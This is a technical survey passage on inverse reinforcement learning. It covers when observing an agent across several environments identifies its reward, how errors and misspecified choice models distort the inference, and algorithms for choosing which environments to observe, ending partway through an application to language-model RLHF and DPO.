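### Assuming the form of the reward

One remedy is to assume more about the reward. In the investment model, an unrestricted reward function has 8,000 entries, one for each combination of 400 states and 20 levels of investment. Rolland and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of three known features, so that only the weights are unknown. The features are the firm's sales, its existing capital after depreciation, and its investment. Their true weights are 1, 1 and −1, because sales and capital are worth having and investment costs money.

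There are now 803 unknowns, made up of 400 entries in each of two value functions and three weights. The corresponding matrix has rank 803, so the two environments that previously left 248 numbers undetermined now determine the reward exactly. They even rule out the usual added constant, because no combination of the three features gives the same nonzero number in every state.

This works because the reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, which rules out a bonus for being in a productive period. That exclusion can't be tested with the data. If the firm's owner did enjoy productive periods for their own sake, the firm would invest in the same way and the method would return the same three weights. Economists can justify the choice of features from a company's accounts, but an observer with no such knowledge of the agent would have to guess which features to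 use.

### Predicting behaviour without identifying the reward

To predict what the agent will do in a new environment, the observer needs only that the remaining consistent rewards agree about it. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for this. Let M₁₂ be the stacked matrix for the two observed environments and M₁₂₃ the matrix for those two and the new one. Every reward consistent with the observed behaviour predicts the right policy in the new environment if and only if

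rank M₁₂₃ − rank M₁₂ = n

where n is the number of states. The new environment brings n new unknowns, the agent's values there. If the rank rises by exactly n, the new equations settle those values and add nothing about the reward, so watching the agent there would teach the observer nothing. If the rank rises by more than n, some reward that fits both observed environments gives the wrong policy in the new one.

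The investment model passes this test even with 248 free numbers. Rolland and colleagues set the volatility of productivity to 0.02 and 0.04 in the observed environments and to 0.6 in the new one, and the recovered reward still predicted the firm's behaviour. On the windy grid, four agents were enough to predict behaviour under any other distribution of winds.

The test also shows when another environment would be useful. Suppose the observer has watched an agent at two discount factors and wants to predict its behaviour at a third. Rolland and colleagues prove that the observer can always do this if one action's transition matrix commutes with all the others, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. An action that leaves the state unchanged satisfies this condition, because its matrix is the identity.

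Without such an action, two discount factors may not predict the third. In a three-state example from the same paper, the third discount factor raises the rank from 4 to 8. That is the rank needed to determine the reward from three environments, so observing the agent at the third discount factor would determine it.

### Environments that are too much alike

The yes-or-no rank condition can mislead an observer who has only estimates of the policies and transition probabilities. Sampling noise in those estimates will usually make a matrix whose true rank is too low appear to have the highest possible rank.

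Rolland and colleagues give a test that allows for errors in the estimated transition probabilities. The observer calculates the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix instead of its rank. This value measures how far the matrix is from having an additional free direction. If every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the truth, and the value exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions, then the rank condition holds for the true matrices. With five actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.8ε.

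Errors in the policies are harder to deal with, because the observer sees only a finite number of the agent's choices. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how serious these errors can be, using an example with two states and two actions. The agent receives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and λ is 1.

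In environment A, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does, so the agent chooses its actions at random. In environment B, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises that probability by a small amount β. The agent's reward favours state 1, so in state 0 it slightly avoids action 0.

The negated reward, which takes away 1 point in state 1, fits environment A perfectly, because an agent with that reward would also choose at random. In environment B, such an agent would slightly favour action 0 in state 0. If β is 0.01, it would take action 0 there 50.2% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the true agent. An observer would need about 50,000 choices to separate the two by two standard errors. Yet the two environments pass the rank condition for every β above zero.

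Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then use the negated reward in a third environment, where the agent always moves from state 0 to state 1 and can then stay by taking action 1 or leave by taking action 0. In state 1, an agent with the true reward stays about 66% of the time, while an agent with the negated reward leaves about 64% of the time. They report that the mistake reduces total discounted reward, including the entropy bonus, by about 4.81 points. The set-up they state gives a smaller loss, about 1.1 points out of 13.8, and even a strictly optimal agent that pursued the negated reward would lose only 4.5. Whatever the exact figure, an observer who had satisfied the rank condition would still have the agent's preference backwards.

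A large change in transition probabilities doesn't help the observer if it doesn't change the effect of the agent's actions. For example, the agent usually lands in state 0 in environment A and in state 1 in environment B. But when β is zero, the agent has no influence in either environment, and the two have exactly the same shaping terms.

#### Principal angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank condition with a graded measure. The shaping terms of an environment form a flat surface through the origin in the space of all rewards. Behaviour in that environment shows which parallel copy of the surface the reward lies on, but not where on it. Behaviour in two environments identifies two such copies, and the reward must lie where they meet.

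A small error in the position of either surface moves their intersection only slightly if they cross at a wide angle, but can move it a long way if they are nearly parallel. Principal angles extend the angle between two planes to surfaces of any dimension. The first principal angle between two environments is always zero, because both surfaces contain the constant rewards, so the relevant angle is the second, θ₂. It is zero exactly when the rank condition fails, and in the two-state example it shrinks towards zero with β.

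Suppose the observer has found a reward under which both observed agents come within ε̂ of the best achievable total. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that in any environment with the same states and actions, an agent trained on that reward then comes within

C ε̂ / sin²(θ₂/2)

of the best achievable total under the true reward. The constant C depends on the environments and on λ but not on the angle. Reducing θ₂ from 60 to 6 degrees makes this bound about 91 times larger.

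The bound is useful for comparing pairs of environments, but not for deciding how much data to collect. For an entropy-regularised agent, C contains a factor of exp(2R/(λ(1 − γ))), where R is the size of the largest possible reward. If R = λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, that factor alone is about 485 million. The authors say the result covers the worst case and that the constants might be improved.

Their simulations suggest that the angle matters in practice too. They placed two agents on a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, and varied how often the wind pushed the agent an additional square. The wind's direction was fixed in each environment, so it wasn't the kind of exogenous variable that prevents identification. More frequent pushes made the angle larger. With 1,000 to a million demonstrations per agent, a larger angle brought the recovered reward closer to the true one. It also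 made the recovered reward work better in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind and relabelled actions.

They also show that a reward recovered from a single environment works approximately in any environment whose largest principal angle with the first is small. To identify the reward, an observer should therefore choose environments that are far apart, but one environment may be enough to predict behaviour in a slightly altered version of it.

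### A wrong model of how the agent chooses

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into policies. Behaviour depends on both, and for any reward there is some planner that produces the observed behaviour from it.

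Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour fails to identify its reward, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the agent has no preferences and its planner always outputs the observed policy. Another is that it greedily maximises a reward of 1 for doing whatever it actually does. A third is that it greedily minimises the negative of that reward. A realistic account of a person, with real preferences and a list of biases, will probably be more complicated than any of these. They conclude that the observer must add assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake, which neither behaviour nor simplicity can supply.

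Adding environments cannot distinguish an agent that maximises a reward from one that minimises its negative, because the two behave identically in every environment. If an agent takes the shortest path to x however the observer moves the walls, it may be seeking x competently or trying to avoid x as incompetently as possible. The identification theorems avoid this ambiguity only by assuming that the agent is more likely to take better actions.

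#### Which errors matter

The observer's model of how an agent chooses may be roughly right but wrong in some detail, which is a more realistic worry than an agent that systematically minimises its own reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study how far an agent can depart from the assumed model before the observer draws false conclusions about its reward.

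A wrong λ does little harm, because it only rescales the inferred rewards and the ranking of plans stays correct. This holds in any number of environments, as long as λ is the same in all of them. Skalse and Abate find that a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities do much more harm in the standard models. The observer then subtracts the wrong future values from the agent's preferences, which makes the inferred reward wrong.

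Adding environments can expose such a mistake, leave it hidden or make it worse. All three happen in the earlier example with two states and two discount factors, where the agent loses 0.9 points for moving to state 1 and gains 1 point for being there.

There the observer took a discount factor of 0.5 to be 0.6 and inferred a wrong reward that still fitted both policies. Suppose the observer adds a third environment and correctly takes its discount factor to be 0.7. Under the wrong reward, the agent would move to state 1 43.4% of the time, but it actually does so 45.0% of the time. After a few thousand choices, the observer would find that no single reward fits all three environments.

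Suppose the observer varies the discount factor by ending episodes at random, and wrongly assumes that the agent has no discount factor of its own, when it has one of 0.9. If the process continues with probability p, the observer believes the discount factor is p, but it is actually 0.9p. A reward of 0.9 for being in state 1, instead of the true reward of 1, then fits the agent's behaviour perfectly at every value of p, so testing more values would not reveal the mistake.

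A different kind of variation, making state 1 a trap that the agent can never leave, would reveal the error. The reward for being there would then recur for ever, and its total would depend heavily on the discount factor. With p at 0.9, the observer would expect the agent to enter the trap on 66% of its moves from state 0, but the agent would do so on 63%.

Environments that are too similar magnify errors in the model just as they magnify sampling errors. Suppose the observer's value for the second discount factor is 0.01 too low. If the true discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, the inferred reward for being in state 1 is 0.98, which is almost right, but if they are 0.9 and 0.89, the inferred reward is 0.5. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the error is in the model.

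A perfect fit across many environments is good evidence for the observer's model of how the agent chooses only if the environments vary in ways that would have revealed a mistake. If the fit fails, that alone doesn't show whether the model is wrong or the agent's reward has changed.

#### Agents that change their minds about the future

People often discount the future in a way that no single discount factor describes. A common model, hyperbolic discounting, divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. An agent that discounts this way prefers 5 points now to 8 points on the next step, which are worth only 4. Five steps earlier it had the opposite preference, because the 5 points were then worth 0.83 and the 8 points 1.14. So it may plan to wait for the 8 points but then take the 5.

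With ordinary exponential discounting, the ambiguity that one environment leaves about the reward doesn't affect which policy is best in that environment. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that with other kinds of discounting, even an observer with the right model of the agent generally can't infer enough about the reward to work out which policy is best for the agent.

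An observer who wrongly assumes ordinary discounting can discover the mistake by varying the length of delays. A hyperbolic agent values a point at 1/2 when it is one step away, 1/3 at two steps and 1/4 at three. An ordinary discounter that also starts at 1/2 values the point at 1/4 at two steps and 1/8 at three. The observer can't distinguish the two agents using only environments in which every reward is one step away.

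#### Assuming less

An observer who doubts the assumed model of the agent's behaviour can use a weaker one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow the observed agents to be imperfect, but this adds an error term to their guarantees, and more data does not shrink that term.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) includes a similar option for agents without an entropy bonus. The observer assumes only that the agent's expected total reward is within t of the best possible, and keeps every reward for which this is true. A larger t makes the observer less likely to exclude the true reward but leaves more candidates. Each new environment can still rule some of them out.

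### Choosing among the rewards that remain

When the observer can't collect more evidence, the usual practice is to pick any reward that fits and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli object that this doesn't show how wrong the result might be. They propose making the decision whose worst outcome across all consistent rewards is least bad. The size of that worst outcome then shows whether the evidence is good enough for the purpose.

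For example, suppose a driver, Alice, is on a three-lane road where she can meet a ball, a square or a triangle. An observer doesn't know how much she values each object, and wants to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true value is 0.39. The observer has one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three comparisons between single trips.

Among the rewards consistent with all six, the answer ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82. An observer who picked a consistent reward arbitrarily could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The midpoint is 0.19 from the truth here. But the range includes zero, so an observer can't tell from the evidence whether Alice prefers right or left, and reporting only the midpoint would hide that.

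*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes the drawbacks of preparing for the worst case when an observer must choose a policy for a new environment. The policy can be too cautious, and the worst case is generally hard to compute. The observer must also choose a limit on the size of rewards, because otherwise the worst possible loss is infinite, and it is unclear how that limit affects the result.

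They propose choosing the policy that does best on average over a bounded set of consistent reward functions. A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards it collects, so its average total over many reward functions equals its total under the average reward function. The observer can therefore find this policy by calculating the average reward function, which they call the centroid, and planning with it.

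The average depends on how the observer weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward function with values between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others, because some are optimal for a larger share of these functions. The observer would in effect expect those policies before seeing any behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli design weightings that treat all policies equally, which removes this bias but doesn't make the average reward more likely to be the agent's own.

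A third approach is to settle the ambiguity by convention, as economists do when they fix the reward of a reference option. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the observer has made that choice, estimates the reward in one environment and uses it in another. The usual method estimates the reward and then plans with it, so any error in the estimate carries into the plan. The paper's method solves both problems together and cancels part of that error. The word "minimax" in the subtitle refers to this estimation technique, not to a worst case over consistent rewards.

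Hao and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments, and fixed the reward of giving no treatment. With 2,500 episodes of expert treatment, the mean squared error in the estimated values of patient states fell from 83.38 to 6.74. The resulting treatment policy hardly improved, with its shortfall from the best policy falling only from 0.171 to 0.168. Both measures were calculated on the assumption that the fixed reward is correct. If leaving a patient untreated is actually worse in some states than in others, a reward that ignores this can still reproduce the experts' decisions in the original environment but recommend the wrong ones in the new environment, however precisely it is estimated.

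## Simulations of choosing which environments to observe

The rank condition lets an experimenter check whether a given set of environments is enough to identify a reward. Choosing that set is a separate problem. Observing an agent often takes substantial resources, and many available environments may provide no new information. Several research groups have designed algorithms to choose environments and tested them on simulated agents.

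### Binary search with full control of the dynamics

Amin and Singh begin with an experimenter who can set any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and sees what a strictly optimal agent does in every state. If the agent has two actions, the experimenter learns the answer to one yes-or-no question about its reward from its choice in each state. The experimenter can ask a different question in each state of a single environment, but needs a series of environments to ask enough questions.

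The first few environments reveal the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. If the agent moves, the other state is worth at least as much. Half of the states drop out as candidates for the best, and the experimenter pairs up the rest.

Next, the experimenter makes the best and worst states impossible to leave. In every other state, the agent can either stay or take a gamble, which sends it to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. If the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the gamble is worth p. Staying therefore shows that the agent's current state is worth at least p, and gambling shows that the state is worth at most p. The experimenter then changes p to halve the remaining range of possible values. The discount factor doesn't affect these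 choices, because staying and gambling each lead to a constant reward from then on.

Suppose that states A, B, C and D have rewards of 2, 4, 1 and 3. In the first environment, the experimenter pairs A with B and C with D, and the agent moves from A to B and from C to D. The best state must be B or D, and the worst must be A or C. In the second environment, the experimenter pairs B with D and A with C, and finds that B is best and C is worst. On the scale from 0 to 1, A is worth 1/3 and D is worth 2/3. The next four environments narrow them down as follows:

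| Environment | p in A | Choice in A | Range for A | p in D | Choice in D | Range for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | gamble | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | stay | 0.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | stay | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 | gamble | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.375 | gamble | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.625 | stay | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.3125 | stay | 0.3125 to 0.375 | 0.6875 | gamble | 0.625 to 0.6875 |

After two more environments, eight in all, each range is 1/64 wide, and its midpoint is within 0.01 of the true value. With 100 states, the same accuracy would take 13 environments, because seven rounds of pairing reveal the best and worst states and the gambles then run in all the other states in parallel. In general, the number of environments needed is O(log(d/ε)), where d is the number of states and ε is the error the experimenter will accept.

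### Choosing from a limited set

Someone who can only move the walls of a maze can't offer such gambles, because a step from one corner never lands the agent in another. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for this case. The rewards consistent with the observations so far fill a region of space, and the experimenter wants to shrink its volume. For each candidate environment, the experimenter works out what the agent would do under each remaining reward, and finds the smallest volume that any of these behaviours would rule out. The experimenter then chooses the environment where this smallest volume is largest.

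A greedy experimenter doesn't plan ahead, but can't do much worse than one who does, because an experiment rules out less volume the more the experimenter has already ruled out. Postponing a good experiment therefore never makes it more valuable. Amin and Singh prove that if the best possible strategy is sure to remove a certain volume with n experiments, the greedy rule removes all but ε of that volume with n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the starting volume. If ε is 1% of V, 46 greedy experiments remove nearly as much volume as the best possible 10.

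Amin and Singh's simulation uses mazes of 10 by 10 squares. One randomly chosen square is worth 10 points, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. Error is the largest mistake about any square's reward, averaged over 20 runs. They first tried 100 different mazes one at a time, with ten settings of a standard method for choosing among the consistent rewards. The best combination of maze and setting still had an error above 5. With 25 mazes chosen greedily, the error fell to 0.27. The better of two methods that drew 25 mazes at random reached 0.97, and the greedy rule matched that after 16 mazes. An error of 0.97 is about as large as missing a 1-point reward completely.

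The greedy rule achieved this even though Amin and Singh could only approximate it, by comparing ten random mazes in each round and estimating volumes from 1,000 sampled rewards. The absolute errors probably make all the methods look better than they are, because Amin and Singh picked one reward from the consistent set using a formula that favours rewards with many zeros, and 94 of the 100 true rewards were zero.

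Volume is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty about the rewards. A region 1 unit long and 0.01 wide has the same area as a square with sides of 0.1, but in the long region one of the two rewards could still take almost any value.

#### Covering the constraints

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study how few environments could be enough for a teacher who already knows the reward to help a learner infer it. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If a maze contains no lava, no amount of feedback there can show how bad lava is. They prove a general version of this for every kind of feedback they consider, including direct comparisons between any two routes. Whenever a second environment allows differences between routes that the first does not, some wrong reward fits all possible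 feedback in the first environment but fails in the second.

Their algorithm lists the constraints on the reward that each environment can supply. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new constraints until it has covered them all. It then chooses pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way. Larian and colleagues generated 50 small grids with different layouts and held out ten for testing. When the feedback consisted of demonstrations, the algorithm used 4.3 grids on average, and the learner then behaved optimally in all the held-out grids. A teacher who picked the same amount of feedback at random used 5.2 grids, and the learner did substantially worse.

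A few well-chosen environments can supply every constraint in a much larger collection. The comparison with the random teacher doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the environments, because that teacher also picked the feedback within them at random. An experimenter who doesn't know the reward can't list the constraints in advance, since they depend on what the agent will do.

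### Tasks with a known reward of their own

People pursue different goals in different tasks but bring some concerns to all of them. A driver who is parking, for example, wants to end up in the space but also to avoid boxing in the neighbouring cars. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) therefore splits the reward into a task-specific part, which the observer knows, and an unknown part that is the same in every task. The shared-reward assumption applies only to the unknown part.

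An experimenter who can choose the tasks can use their known rewards to measure the agent's unknown reward. In every state, the agent can either stay or move permanently to a reference state worth 0. Suppose that a state is worth 0.3 to the agent. With no task reward, the agent stays. If the experimenter adds a penalty of 0.5 to the state, the total is −0.2 and the agent leaves. With a penalty of 0.25, the total is 0.05 and the agent stays. From these two choices, the experimenter can infer that the state is worth between 0.25 and 0.5.

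If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven such tasks are enough to determine each one to within 0.01. This number doesn't depend on how many states there are, because the experimenter no longer has to search for the best and worst states. The rewards can also be measured in units of the charges, so their scale is no longer ambiguous, even for a strictly optimal agent.

No comparable result holds when someone else chooses the tasks. Amin and colleagues consider an adversary, who could repeat one task forever and so reveal nothing new. In each task, the observer proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. They show that the observer can still limit the number of such mistakes.

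The observer keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains every reward still possible, and plans as if the reward at its centre were true. Suppose that the person corrects the proposed policy. The proposal was at least as good as the correction under the central reward but worse under the true one, so the true reward must lie on one side of a plane through the centre. The observer discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. The number of mistakes is at most of the order of

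d² log(d/ε)

where d is now one less than the number of states. With 100 states and ε = 0.01, this is about 90,000, times a constant, compared with seven tasks for an experimenter who chooses them. The ellipsoids shrink slowly in many dimensions. With 100 states, each mistake is sure to remove only about 0.5% of the volume.

The bound limits how many mistakes the observer makes but not when they happen. An adversary can offer a thousand familiar tasks, on which the observer behaves perfectly, and then one that exposes an ambiguity the earlier tasks left unresolved. A long run of correct predictions is therefore weak evidence about the reward if the observer had no influence over which tasks it faced.

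### Looking for environments where the current estimate would fail

Some uncertainty about a reward makes no difference to behaviour in any environment the experimenter cares about. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid using demonstrations to reduce it. Their observer starts with a probability distribution over rewards and updates it after each demonstration. For every available environment, the observer finds the policy with the smallest expected loss, meaning the average amount by which it falls short of the best policy for each possible reward. The next demonstration takes place in the environment where this minimum loss is largest. If the minimum loss is zero everywhere, the observer's average reward leads to optimal behaviour in every available environment, and further demonstrations there can't improve that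 behaviour.

One simulation of the method uses a maze with three goal squares, each worth 1 point, and strips of lava that carry a 1-point penalty. The observer can move the obstacles but not the goals or the lava, and sees two demonstrations in each maze. An expert in a fixed maze always walks to the nearest goal, so its demonstrations don't reveal the other two. The algorithm tends to produce mazes in which the expert has to go to a goal the observer doesn't yet know about. After three mazes, the observer had located all three goals and most of the lava. Randomly placed obstacles didn't reveal all the goals in three rounds, or in eight rounds on a second layout.

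These mazes illustrate individual runs. Kleine Buening and colleagues also ran larger tests with a continuous maze and three simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer). The observer saw 50 demonstrations, either all in one environment or spread over five or ten. The researchers then trained a new agent on the inferred reward in ten unseen environments. The table gives the agent's average score and standard error, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

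| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |

In every task, choosing the environments gave a better result than using a single environment. The evidence that choosing them is better than drawing them at random is much weaker. Random environments did slightly better for Hopper and HalfCheetah, and none of the four differences between chosen and random environments reaches two standard errors. Swimmer is also a poor test of whether a reward transfers, because an agent that copied the expert's movements from the original environment scored 130.

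The method also takes a lot of computation. The number of policies the observer has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds, and five rounds with a simulated robot took between half a day and a day on one machine. Kleine Buening and colleagues give no guarantee about how many demonstrations the method needs.

### Information as curvature

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee for entropy-regularised agents. In each round, the observer can ask for demonstrations in any environment from a fixed list. The aim is to infer a reward that works well in every environment on the list.

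They measure how informative an environment is by the curvature of its value function. Let θ be the list of unknown numbers that define the reward, and V*(θ) the highest expected total, including the entropy bonus, that an agent with that reward can achieve in environment P. The information that P provides is the matrix of second derivatives

H_P(θ) = ∇²V*(θ)

The first derivative with respect to a square's reward is the expected number of visits to that square, because raising the reward by a tiny amount raises the total by that amount times the expected visits. The second derivatives therefore give the change in expected visits as the rewards change. If the curvature is zero in some direction, changing the rewards in that direction doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, so no number of demonstrations in that environment will reveal the change. This is true of potential shaping and of any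 change to the rewards of states that the agent can't reach.

If an agent makes a single choice between two options with rewards a and b, and λ = 1, then V* = log(eᵃ + eᵇ). Adding the same amount to both rewards raises V* by that amount, so the curvature in that direction is zero. If only a changes, the curvature is q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the agent takes the first option. This is 0.25 when the agent is indifferent and about 0.01 when it takes one option 99% of the time, so one choice by an indifferent agent gives about as much information as 25 choices by an agent with that strong a preference. To compare two rewards, an experimenter should look for environments where the agent is nearly indifferent between them.

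#### The selection rule

Information from different rounds adds up, so after k rounds the observer has a total H_k, the sum of the matrices for the environments used so far. A further round in P is valuable if P provides information where H_k has little. Villin and colleagues measure this by

g_k(P) = ‖ H_k^(−1/2) H_P H_k^(−1/2) ‖

which is the largest ratio, over all directions that the list can inform, of the new information to the old. Suppose that the observer has 100 units of information about one reward and 1 unit about another. An environment that offers 10 units about the first has a gain of 0.1, while one that offers a single unit about the second has a gain of 1, and is the better choice.

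They prove that the loss from using the current estimate in P is at most g_k(P) times a factor that is the same for every environment. The environment where the most remains to be learned therefore also has the highest bound on this loss. Kleine Buening and colleagues look for much the same environment but must compute many more policies to find it.

The curvature depends on the reward the observer is trying to find. In the example with two options, the observer can't calculate q(1 − q) without an estimate of q. The algorithm therefore starts with a warm-up phase, in which the observer goes through the list in turn until the estimate is good enough. After that, the observer always picks the environment with the largest estimated gain.

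With n rounds of m demonstrations each, the worst loss on the list is then at most of the order of

d⋆ d_U / (nm)

apart from logarithmic factors, provided that m is not too large and the warm-up takes no more than half the rounds. Here d_U is the number of independent directions of the reward that the list can inform, and d⋆ is a related quantity that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. Twice as many demonstrations halve the bound. The number of environments on the list affects only the length of the warm-up. If the observer kept going through the list in turn and only one environment was informative, the number of environments would replace d_U in the bound. With 1,000 environments and a d_U of 50, that makes it 20 times larger.

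For an environment that isn't on the list, the bound has a second term, which measures how much behaviour in that environment depends on directions of the reward that the listed environments give no information about. For example, an observer who has only watched an agent in mazes where it can't affect the weather it experiences would face this error in a maze with a door into the rain. More demonstrations can't reduce this term, so the only remedy is to put better environments on the list.

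### Tests of the curvature rule

Villin and colleagues first tested the rule on random problems with 20 states, five actions and ten available environments. They used principal angles to control how different the environments were. When all ten carried the same information, choosing among them made no difference. When they were all about equally different from one another, the rule led the observer to use them almost equally often. The rule helped most when the differences were uneven. The observer then concentrated on environments that were informative about many of the others, and on the one least like the rest.

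After 100 demonstrations, they used the inferred reward in 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the loss in the worst of these, multiplied by 100.

| Source of the demonstrations | Evenly different environments | Unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature rule from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Curvature rule after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Largest expected loss (the 2024 method) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
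| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the evenly different set, nearly all the improvement came from using more than one environment, and the order hardly mattered. In the uneven set, taking the environments in turn instead of using only one reduced the loss by about 4.8, and choosing them with the curvature rule reduced it by a further 7.0. An agent that copied the expert's behaviour from a single environment, without inferring a reward, had losses of 15.05 and 20.01, lower than those of an agent with a reward inferred from a single environment.

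The second test used lists of 100 mazes, each with 49 squares. The agent earned points only by waiting on one of three goal squares. With the curvature rule, the observer needed 20 demonstrations without a warm-up, or about 60 with one, to reach the same loss as an observer who took the mazes in turn and had seen all 100 once.

Each demonstration lasted 100 steps, so the agent had a deadline. The results on deadlines imply that unlimited data from one maze where the agent can reach every square would identify the reward up to a constant. The comparison is therefore about how fast an observer learns from a few demonstrations.

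The warm-up, which the proof requires, slowed learning in every maze test. In the uneven random problems, a warm-up that took a third of the rounds raised the final loss by about 15%. Villin and colleagues suggest that the rule may not need a warm-up because it starts on its own with environments that give information about directions not yet covered.

Observing the agent between choices of environment did matter. The researchers also tried choosing all the environments in advance, using the curvature for an agent with no preferences. This worked fairly well in the random problems, but in the mazes it did worse than taking the environments in turn.

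#### Mazes with no reachable goal

In about a third of the mazes, walls cut the agent off from all three goals, and the curvature rule often picked these mazes. If the rest of such a maze is open, an entropy-regularised agent wanders it at random. If any accessible square had a higher reward than the others, the agent would go there more often, so its random wandering shows that those squares all have the same reward. A single maze can therefore determine dozens of unknown rewards, and the observer can use the remaining demonstrations to learn about the goals.

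An unsolvable maze can provide information about an agent's reward if the maze is open. Aimless behaviour there is good evidence about the reward, provided that the observer knows the agent would have pursued anything it valued. Kleine Buening and colleagues wrote that unsolvable mazes provide no information, which is nearly true if the walls confine the agent to a corner, where it can reveal its preferences about only a few squares.

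### One true reward by construction

In all these simulations, the researchers wrote down a reward function and generated the agent's behaviour from it. Except in the simulations with robots and the continuous maze, the environments had few enough states to list them all, and the observer knew the transition probabilities. To choose the next environment, the observer had to calculate what agents with various rewards would do in each candidate. Villin and colleagues leave larger problems, where this calculation is only approximate, to future work.

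They also assume the observer knows how random the agent is. If the assumed level of randomness is wrong, the loss has an extra term that no amount of data removes. Their bound on this term grows with the square of the relative error, so it is 25 times as large for a 50% error as for a 10% error. They allow the agent's behaviour to reflect a reward slightly different from the intended one, but that reward must be the same in every environment.

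Simulations of this kind can't show what the algorithms would do with an agent that has no single reward. Suppose an agent chooses between x and y, with λ = 1. In half of the environments it values x 2 points more than y, and in the other half it values y 2 points more than x. It takes its preferred option 88% of the time in each environment, but overall it takes x and y equally often, so the single reward that best fits its behaviour gives them equal value.

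The curvature is highest for an indifferent agent, so after 100 choices the observer would calculate a standard error of only 0.2 points for the difference between x and y, even though the true difference is 2 points in every environment. The calculated information depends on the fitted reward and the environments used, but not on how well the reward fits. To discover the mistake, the observer would have to compare the agent's choices in each environment with the fitted reward's predictions.

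Efficient selection can make that comparison harder. The curvature rule reduces the number of demonstrations needed by returning to a few informative environments and neglecting those predicted to add little information. These predictions assume that the reward is the same in every environment. To test that assumption, an experimenter needs some observations from environments that would add nothing new if it were true.

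## Applying the theorems to prompts, system instructions and tools

A simulated agent comes with a list of states and actions, but an observer has to choose these for a language model before any of the theorems apply. The usual description works with tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time. The state is the prompt plus the response so far, the action is the next token, and the transition dynamics add that token to the end. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) illustrate this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* with the prompt "The color of the sky", to which a model adds "is" and then "blue". An end token finishes the response, after which the state never changes. They call this setup a decision process without a reward function, because the reward is the only part the observer doesn't know in advance.

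Each prompt is the root of a tree of possible texts. Each token leads along one branch, and only one path leads from the prompt to any given text. A model that has started on a prompt can't return to an earlier state or cross into another prompt's tree. Experimenters can't change what adding a token does, as they could change a maze by moving its walls. But unlike researchers studying mice or car buyers, they can put the model into any state by supplying the text, and if they can read its output probabilities, they know its policy there exactly.

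### Rewards for whole responses

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit a reward function R(x,y) to these comparisons, where x is the prompt and y is the response. They then train the model to earn a high reward, but penalise it for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the same model before this stage of training. Training therefore tries to maximise the average of

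R(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities of the response under the trained model and the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(R(x,y)/β), then divides by a number Z(x) that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs and rearranging gives

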